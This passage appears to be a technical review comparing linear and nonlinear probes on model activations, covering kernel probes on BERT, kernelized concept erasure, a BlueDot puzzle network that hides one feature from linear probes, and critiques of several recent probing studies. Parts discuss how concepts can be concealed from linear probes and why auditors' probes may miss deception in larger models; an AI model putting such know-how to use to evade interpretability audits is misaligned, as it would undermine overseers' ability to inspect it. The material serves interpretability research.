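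distance² = κ(rᵢ, rᵢ) − 2κ(rᵢ, rⱼ) + κ(rⱼ, rⱼ)

The kernel compares B rᵢ with B rⱼ, so the nonlinear probe learns the same number of weights as the linear one. Using the final layer of multilingual BERT, they measured the percentage of links that each probe recovered, ignoring direction:

| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | Radial-basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
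| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 41.6 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 44.5 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 61.7 |

The radial-basis kernel was significantly better than the linear probe in every language. The sigmoid kernel, which applies a hyperbolic tangent to the dot product, was always worse, so nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the gain. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified these probes and again found the radial-basis version more effective than the linear one for BERT.

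White and colleagues suggest that the kernel does well because it resembles self-attention. If B rᵢ and B rⱼ both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2(B rᵢ) · (B rⱼ). For a suitable bandwidth, the kernel is then proportional to

exp((B rᵢ) · (B rⱼ) / √k)

where k is the number of rows in B. BERT's attention heads have the same formula before the weights are made to add up to 1, except that a head has two matrices, K and Q, in place of B.

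The kernel resembles an attention head less closely than the formula suggests. The probe doesn't force the projected activations to have length 1. Even when they do, the kernel treats every word as most similar to itself and gives the same value in both directions, while a head can attend strongly from one word to another and not back. This makes the kernel closer to a restricted head, with K equal to Q, than to a real one. Pimentel and colleagues later took this work as one inspiration for the restricted version of their attentional probe, which recovered less syntax than the full version. Also, no attention head reads BERT's final layer, though White and colleagues reply that each layer passes on most of what it receives, so the final activations should resemble the earlier ones.

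The kernel's success may also come from the limit on its distance, which can never exceed √2, while any two words without a direct link are at least 2 links apart in the tree. Training can only push all such pairs towards the maximum, so it concentrates on separating linked words from the rest, which is what the percentage of links recovered measures. On a measure that compares distances between all pairs of words, the radial-basis probe was best in only two of the six languages. White and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel's focus on nearby words may explain part of the pattern. The results are therefore weaker evidence that BERT encodes syntax nonlinearly than the gains suggest.

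### Erasing a concept from one kernel at a time

Different kernel probes can also give very different results. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. They trained an eraser to delete a direction in a kernel's feature space, against a kernel classifier that was trained to predict from what remained whether a word is associated with men or women. Since the features are not word vectors, they then trained an MLP to edit the original vectors to the same effect.

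Before any erasure, every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, Ravfogel and colleagues trained new classifiers on the edited vectors:

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, same settings | Same kernel, other settings | MLP, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Radial-basis | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 97% |
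| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 97% |

The Laplace kernel is like the radial-basis one, but adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Protection against one kernel hardly carried over to other probes. Erasure with a polynomial kernel reduced that kernel's accuracy to near chance, but a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender almost perfectly. Combining all the kernels into one didn't help, since the MLP still reached 97%.

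The sigmoid kernel probe easily found gender in the original vectors, where a weighted sum was enough. After every kind of erasure it scored 49%, even when the MLP could still recover gender from the same vectors. So passing a positive control on the original, linear code didn't show that the probe could find gender after erasure.

These vectors are an unusually hard case, because the eraser altered them specifically to defeat one kernel. Ordinary training doesn't target a particular probe, so null results may carry over between kernels more often in practice. But the experiment shows that a null result from one kernel need not hold even for the same kernel with a different bandwidth or degree.

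### Low-rank probes

A low-rank probe first projects the activations onto k directions, z = P r, and then classifies z. If that classifier is linear, the projection doesn't help with nonlinear codes:

u · z + c = u · (P r) + c = (Pᵀu) · r + c

A low-rank probe that projects activations to k dimensions with a matrix P and then applies linear weights u is an ordinary linear probe with weights Pᵀu. For a yes/no concept, a linear probe reads only one direction, so a low-rank probe with a learned P can represent the same functions as a full linear probe for every k. If the experimenter fixes P in advance, for example by keeping the directions in which the activations vary most, the probe can represent fewer functions and may miss a concept that accounts for little of the variation. With many classes, even a learned projection restricts the probe when k is too small.

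Projecting can still help a probe learn from limited data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* includes a probe that projects activations onto two dimensions to separate a statement's truth from its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). But a null result from any low-rank probe with a linear readout supports no stronger claim than a null result from a well-trained linear probe would.

A nonlinear readout changes this. In the two-sign example, one direction is enough. The sum z = x₁ + x₂ is 2 or −2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so z² gives the answer although no linear function of z does. A general version uses a quadratic readout,

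score = zᵀ A z + u · z + c

or puts a small MLP on z. The probe in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that multiplied two linear readings is of this kind, with k = 2. At a width of 4,096, a projection onto 64 directions with a quadratic readout has about 264,000 weights, compared with 8.4 million for a full quadratic probe. It can represent any quadratic rule that depends on at most 64 directions, but it misses a concept spread over more.

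k can be chosen to match the dimension of an attention head. The attentional probe, for example, uses k = 64 to match a BERT head, and it compares words as the head does, by multiplying two learned projections, the key and the query. A linear classifier on a 64-dimensional projection of a single word's activations has the same dimension but doesn't compare words.

A head also copies content between words through a third projection, the value, which has 64 numbers. Anything it takes from a word must pass through that word's key or value, which together have 128 numbers. A probe with k = 128, the model's own normalisation and a very expressive readout could therefore set an upper limit on what any single head can take from the word. If such a probe failed despite good training, no single head of that size could carry the concept to another word. The limit doesn't apply to the whole layer, because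 the 64-number values of BERT's twelve heads can together carry all 768 activations.

### A feature hidden from linear probes

These families can be compared directly on *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The puzzle provided a network that predicts eight yes/no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or a person's name. At one layer, the network represents all but one of the features linearly. Entrants had to find the exception and explain how the network represents it.

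The network uses a frozen language model to turn each text into 384 numbers, then passes them through five layers. The puzzle concerns the 64 activations after the second layer. One entrant trained a linear probe and a small MLP on these activations for each feature. For seven features, the two probes had nearly identical AUROCs, all above 0.99. For "country" (whether the text mentions a country), the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the MLP 0.987.

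The network itself predicts "country" with over 95% accuracy from the same 64 activations, so the linear probe's poor result does not mean the information is absent. A matched probe would have two hidden layers and a readout, like the rest of the network. A probe with this architecture can predict "country" accurately, so if it had failed, the problem would have been in its training.

The entrant then tried simpler explanations of what the MLP had found:

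| Score used to predict "country" | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all 64 activations | 0.487 |
| Length of the activation vector (shorter means "yes") | 0.79 |
| Quadratic function of the top 2 principal components | 0.86 |
| Quadratic function of the top 8 principal components | 0.973 |
| Square of the projection onto the "food" direction | 0.976 |
| MLP | 0.987 |

The quadratic function of eight principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) depended mainly on one direction, nearly the same one that a linear probe uses for "food". Along that direction, clearly positive values mean that the text mentions a food, clearly negative values mean that it doesn't, and values near zero mean that it mentions a country. The two features were almost independent in the data, so the network was storing two separate facts along one direction.

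An MLP needs only two hidden units to use this code. If z is the projection onto the food direction, the units can compute max(0, z) and max(0, −z), which sum to |z|. Since |z| ranks the texts in the same order as z², it has the same AUROC of 0.976. A gated layer could compute z² itself with two units.

A degree-2 polynomial kernel contains the square, so it can represent the rule too. A radial-basis kernel can do so with one bump that is narrow along the food direction and wide in the others, but a standard radial-basis kernel has the same width in every direction. A single bump centred at zero then ranks texts by the length of their activation vectors, which gives only 0.79. Training can combine many bumps to do better, but it has to learn from examples that one direction matters more than the other 63. The learned matrix in White and colleagues' kernel would let a probe stretch that direction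 instead.

A low-rank probe needs a nonlinear readout here, because with a linear one it would find nothing, like any other linear probe. Another entrant trained probes that projected the activations onto k directions and then applied a small nonlinear network. One direction gave an accuracy of 94.7% and two gave 97.3%, about the same as using all 64 activations.

The second entrant instead described the code as a position in a plane. Texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out, while the direction from the centre encodes food and sentiment. Projecting the plane onto a line puts the texts that mention a country near the middle, which is why a single direction works almost as well. To test whether the network uses the plane, the entrant moved each text's activations towards or away from the centre and changed nothing outside the plane. Moving texts without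 a country inward changed the network's answer 82% of the time, and moving texts with a country outward changed it 99% of the time. The next layer approximates the distance from the centre with ordinary ReLU units, each of which responds on one side of a line across the plane. Later layers can read this distance with a weighted sum.

BlueDot built the network for the puzzle and told entrants that one feature was not linear, so the result doesn't show how often models store concepts this way. The second entrant suspected that BlueDot had trained the network to hide "country" from linear probes at that layer. The entrants also knew that the remaining layers could read "country", because it was one of the network's outputs. Auditors often don't have this advantage. If a model used a concept only as an intermediate step, an auditor could not tell from the model's output that a linear probe had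 missed it.

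## What nonlinear probes found where linear ones failed

The entrants who solved BlueDot's puzzle knew that the network could read the feature their linear probes had missed, but researchers who study ordinary models rarely know whether this is the case. When a linear probe does badly, some of them train a small MLP on the same activations to check whether the model encodes the concept nonlinearly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 made this comparison. In most of them, the MLP did little better than the linear probe, and some of the researchers concluded that the model no longer encoded the concept.

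### Answers that no decoder could read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* compares what decoders can read from a model with what steering can make it say. It tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a word's first letter or an object's colour. The paper steers with a function vector, which is the average of the activations at the last token of prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average for prompts without them. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations for a new prompt tends to make the model do the task.

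Three decoders looked for the answer in the last token's activations, without steering. One was the logit lens. Another was a reduced tuned lens that could only rescale and shift each activation. The third was an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, trained on labeled examples to pick a token from the model's whole vocabulary. A decoder counted as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among its top ten guesses on at least 10% of prompts. For the 72 combinations of model and task, the results were:

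| Simplest decoder that found the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

In the five combinations where every decoder failed, steering still produced the right answer on 44% to 90% of prompts. The paper attributes the decoders' failures to "a genuine absence of decodable information".

The MLP also had to beat a control probe by at least 5 percentage points. The control was a second MLP trained on the same activations, but with each input given a random answer from the same task. Without this check, the experimenter would have declared object colour decodable in all six models. The MLP had the right colour in its top ten on 82% to 88% of prompts in each model, but the control probes scored 88% to 99%. The data contain only about eight colours, so a probe can score this well by listing them all, whatever the object is.

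The check was right to reject those successes, but the rejections don't show that the information is absent. With ten guesses and only eight colours, a perfect probe scores about the same as one that reads nothing. On Mistral Instruct, the control scored 98.5%, so even a perfect probe would have failed the check. Three of the five unreadable combinations are for object colour. Scoring only the top guess would have made the test more informative.

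The other two are synonyms on Mistral Instruct and first letters on Llama Base. The MLP's failure there would mean more if it usually found answers that were present, but often it didn't:

| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base, English to Spanish | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral Base, past tense | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma Base, capitals | 93% | 0% |
| Gemma Instruct, plurals | 90% | 0% |

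The likely reason is how the experimenter split the data. No input appeared in both the training set and the test set, and in these tasks nearly every input has its own answer. So the MLP had to predict words that had never been right answers in training, and training had pushed such words down its ranking. The logit lens avoids this problem because it uses the model's own output matrix. The synonym task likely has the same problem. First letters recur across words, so the MLP's failure on Llama Base (33%, against 31% for the control) is the fairest of the five failures, though the probe had only about 69 words to learn from.

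The MLP's successes are weaker evidence of nonlinear codes than the paper suggests, because the paper didn't compare it with a linear probe trained on the same labels. On Gemma Instruct, the logit lens identified the first letter on 8% of prompts and the MLP on 91%. But the lens was tested for the letter's token without a leading space, and a model completing "The first letter of apple is" would normally output a space first. A trained linear probe might have scored much closer to the MLP.

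A similar mismatch may explain one of the paper's most striking cases. Steering made Llama Base name the right capital on 88% of prompts, but the logit lens, applied to the steered activations, ranked the capital in the top ten on at most 8% of prompts at any later layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so either the model wrote the capital after some other token, or the lens test checked for the wrong token. The steering score accepts an answer anywhere in the five tokens the model writes, while the lens test checks only one.

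### Whether steering refutes the argument from a matched probe

Even if steering can produce an answer that no probe can read, a probe's failure can still be evidence that the later layers can't use a concept, because the probes read the activations before steering changes them. On Mistral Instruct, adding the vector raised the logit lens's score for colour from 1% to 92%. The model seems to have computed the colours only after steering, so its steered answers don't show that the original activations already held them.

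However, the answers show that the model had the information it needed to work them out. The experimenter adds the same vector for every country, so the vector can't determine which capital the model names. The model has to get that from the prompt, probably by attending to the country's name at an earlier token. Let r be the activations at all tokens, v the added vector and m the function that the later layers compute. The steered output is m(r + v), which is a function of the original r. A matched family that reads every token and can add a constant vector contains this function, so under that family r has high V-information about the capital, meaning the capital was usable before steering even if the model hadn't computed it.

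The five unreadable combinations are therefore not counterexamples to the argument from a matched probe. The MLP read one token, had no attention, and had about a tenth as many hidden units as a typical MLP layer in models of this width, so its failure is little evidence of what 20 or more remaining layers could do.

### Spatial relations in captions

CLIP, a vision-language model, converts a caption and an image into vectors and compares them. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* tests whether its text encoder encodes spatial relations. The researchers built captions of up to five sentences and changed one relation in each, such as "on" to "beneath". They trained probes on about 1,200 original captions to predict the relation from the activations at the end-of-text token, which serves as CLIP's summary of the caption. They then tested the probes on 242 edited captions. The score is the share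 of edited captions for which the probe predicts the new relation, minus the 1/16 expected from guessing among 16 relations.

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

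The MLP had two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units. When probing the last layer, it got only about five more captions right than the linear probe. The researchers infer that the summary loses the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

Good evidence supports a cautious version of this claim. Linear probes on the edited word's own tokens scored 0.930 out of a possible 0.938, so the labels and the training method work where the relation is easy to read. After the last layer, CLIP only normalises the summary, applies a linear projection and compares the result with the image. A linear probe is therefore close to a matched probe at that point, and the MLP's result matters less than it would in the middle of a network.

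But "loses" is too strong, because the MLP missed much of what a linear probe found in the word counts and could have missed something in the summary too. The labels are also ambiguous, since a caption may contain several relations and nothing in it indicates which one the researchers will change. When they cut each caption down to the edited sentence, the linear probe's score at the last layer rose from 0.066 to 0.487. This ambiguity affects the word counts too, so it can't explain why the summary scored so much lower, but it makes both scores a poor measure of how much information is there.

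A test without probes also suggests that some of the relation survives. The researchers compared how well CLIP matched an image to its original caption and to an edited one. If the summary carried nothing about the relation, neither caption should consistently score higher. The original scored higher 62% of the time when the edit changed a colour, but only 34% of the time when it changed a spatial relation. The spatial change therefore affected CLIP's output, usually in the wrong direction.

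At layer 2, the MLP scored much higher than the linear probe. A researcher using only linear probes would have concluded that the relation was slightly harder to read at layer 2 than at the last layer, but the MLP scored much higher at layer 2 than at the last layer. Its layer 2 score was about the same as its score on the word counts, which suggests that the summary token already contained much of what the words reveal.

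### Spatial relations in language models

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues got a very different result for spatial relations in Llama-3.2-3B. They built short texts from 61 objects and six relations, such as "The cup is above the table", and probed the last token before the full stop. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly at every layer they tested, and nonlinear probes did no better. They also steered the model along the directions they found and report that its predictions depend on those directions.

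The word for the relation was only a few tokens back in the same sentence, so this was a much easier test than a five-sentence caption. The linear probe's success is direct evidence of a linear code. The tie with the nonlinear probe adds little because the linear probe left almost no room for improvement, and the same is true of the small gap that Jiang found on formal tasks.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that describe someone turning left or right by multiples of 90°. The model has to keep track of which way the person faces, which the text doesn't state. Linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but did much worse on the resulting orientation. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on orientation rose over roughly the first 20 layers and then fell. Yang and colleagues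 suggest that it fell because the later layers had switched to choosing an answer.

A nonlinear probe could help here because the orientation is the sum of the turns with any full circles removed, and a weighted sum can't remove them. In preliminary tests, MLP probes led to the same conclusions as linear ones, so the researchers kept the linear probes. But each probe read only one token, at the end of a turn, and the earlier turns were described at earlier tokens, so even a large MLP may have lacked information about some of the turns it needed.

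### Speaking style in audio models

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) probed four audio models for seven speaking styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. The models were Whisper-large-v2, Qwen2-Audio-7B, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Chroma-4B. The recordings repeat the same sentences in different styles, so the words alone don't reveal the style. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over time, trained probes on three speakers and tested them on a fourth.

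To check whether linear probes had missed anything, Koduru and colleagues trained MLP probes with 256 hidden units at 19 layers near the boundaries between the models' components. The MLPs' accuracy ranged from 4.1 percentage points below the linear probes' to 0.4 points above, and averaged 1.0 point below. They conclude that the linear probes were close to the limit of what any probe could decode.

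The figures don't support that conclusion. The MLP scored lower than the linear probe at 15 of the 19 layers, which suggests a problem with its training. A flexible probe trained on only three speakers can easily learn habits that the fourth doesn't share. This overfitting could also hide a real nonlinear code.

The results for Chroma contain stronger evidence that both probes missed something. Chroma passes sound through an audio encoder, then a language-model backbone and a small decoder:

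| Place in Chroma | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, best layer | 85% | 85% |
| Backbone, entry | 57% | 56% |
| Backbone, 12 layers later | 80% | 79% |
| Decoder, entry | 66% | 62% |
| Decoder, exit | 60% | 57% |

Koduru and colleagues write that style collapses completely before the backbone, which then partly reconstructs it from context. But even the lowest scores in the table are well above the 14% expected from guessing. The recovery to 80% is also hard to explain if the style was gone, because the backbone computes its later activations from those at its entry, and by the data processing inequality this can't add information about the style. The words can't supply it either, since the speakers used the same sentences for every style. Unless the sound reaches the later layers by another route, the entry activations must already have contained the information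 behind that 80%.

Averaging over time may have hidden the laughter, which comes and goes within a sentence, because an average discards that pattern. The probes also left out any tokens that don't represent sound. The backbone can use both the pattern and those tokens, but an MLP can't recover either from the average. The agreement between the two probes at the backbone's entry therefore shows only that they shared a limitation.

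### Word identity and grammar

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear and MLP probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. The probes predicted a word's lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Inflection stayed readable at every depth, with accuracy around 90% or more in most languages. Lexemes became harder to read in deeper layers. In Turkish, the linear probe's accuracy on them fell from 95% to 25%. The MLP, which had 64 hidden units, scored slightly higher than the linear probe on lexemes at most depths.

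For the control task, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes, and on average the linear probes were more selective than the MLPs. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the MLPs' extra capacity mostly captures spurious correlations.

For lexemes, though, low selectivity is almost guaranteed, because a lexeme is nearly a fixed label for each word form, and so is the random label. A probe could therefore score the same on both tasks whether or not the activations identify every word form. The accuracy figures are more useful here because they would be high if the activations do and low if they don't.

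The two probes also differed in more than linearity. The linear probe fitted zeros and ones by least squares, while the MLP chose among the labels with a softmax. The MLP also had a 64-unit hidden layer, a bottleneck the linear probe lacked, through which it had to distinguish a large set of lexemes. The small differences between their results are therefore poor evidence about whether deeper layers represent lexemes nonlinearly.

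Lexeme accuracy also depended heavily on which activations were probed. In the middle layers, it was roughly 20–40% from the outputs of attention heads but 60–90% from the full activations, to which each layer adds its results. A researcher who probed only the heads would have reported a much steeper drop in accuracy.

Li and Subramani steered inflection too, by adding the difference between the average activations for two forms. They judged success by whether a linear probe's prediction changed, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect on the models' own outputs. A large enough push from one class mean towards the other will usually change the probe's prediction even if the model doesn't use that direction, so this experiment doesn't test whether the model uses it.

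### Judging the claims by the same questions

The table compares the main claims that information is absent or lost by how closely the probe's expressivity matched that of the later layers, whether the probe could find information known to be present, which activations it read, and whether anyone intervened.

| Study and claim | Match with later layers | Positive control | Activations read | Intervention |
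|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steerable but Not Decodable*: answers absent in five combinations | Poor | MLP missed answers the logit lens found | Last token | Steering produced the answers |
| *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*: CLIP's summary loses relations | Close at the last layer | Linear probe passed on the relation's own tokens; MLP was weak on word counts | Summary token, average over tokens and the relation's own tokens | Changed captions altered the match with the image |
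| Koduru and colleagues: style collapses before Chroma's backbone | Poor | Style became readable again 12 layers later | Average over audio tokens | None on style in Chroma |
| Li and Subramani: lexemes weaken with depth | Poor | Inflection stayed readable | Last token of the word | None on lexemes |

The claim about CLIP is the best supported, provided it concerns what a linear readout can get from the summary. CLIP uses the summary in a similar way, and the researchers also checked other tokens. The claim about lexemes is also reasonable if "weaken" means only that lexemes are harder to read with small probes. In a left-to-right language model, the activations almost certainly still determine the word.

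The claims about Chroma and the five unreadable answers are much weaker. In both cases, later layers produced what the probes had missed. A larger MLP on the same input might not have helped, because the missing information was probably at other tokens or in the order of events. An attention-based probe that read all the tokens would have been a better test.

### How far small gains support linear coding

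If MLP probes rarely beat linear ones, the simplest explanation is that models store most concepts linearly. This is well supported for concepts that linear probes decode almost perfectly, such as inflection or the relation in a short sentence, but the support comes from the linear probes' high accuracy rather than from the MLPs' failure to improve on it.

When a linear probe does badly and an MLP does only slightly better, the result is good evidence against a nonlinear code only if the MLP would usually have found one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a layer holds a concept in a nonlinear code that the linear probe can't read. If the MLP finds such codes 95% of the time, the chance drops to about 2% when it finds nothing. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance drops only to about 26%. Researchers can estimate the MLP's detection rate by planting nonlinear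 codes and checking how often it finds them. An MLP that scores below a linear probe, as most did in the audio study, gives little reason to expect a rate near 95%.

The choice of concepts also favours small gains from nonlinear probes. Many of these studies probe for something that a word in the input names outright, such as a relation, a turn to the left or a past tense. A model can pass on such a word's meaning without computing anything new. Nonlinear probes may be needed more often for concepts that a model has to work out from several pieces of information, or that someone has trained it to hide from linear probes, as BlueDot's designers may have done. Most of the models here also have 9 billion parameters or fewer. Small gains on speaking style or spatial relations are therefore weak evidence that a linear probe would find deception in a much larger model.

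Large gains need the same care, because the probe-gap study and *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared an MLP trained on labels with a logit lens that used none. The comparison on CLIP's second layer is cleaner because both probes used the same labels and captions. The MLP identified the right relation for about 40 more of the 242 test captions than the linear probe did, so at least in this case, a linear probe alone would have badly underestimated what the next layers could extract.
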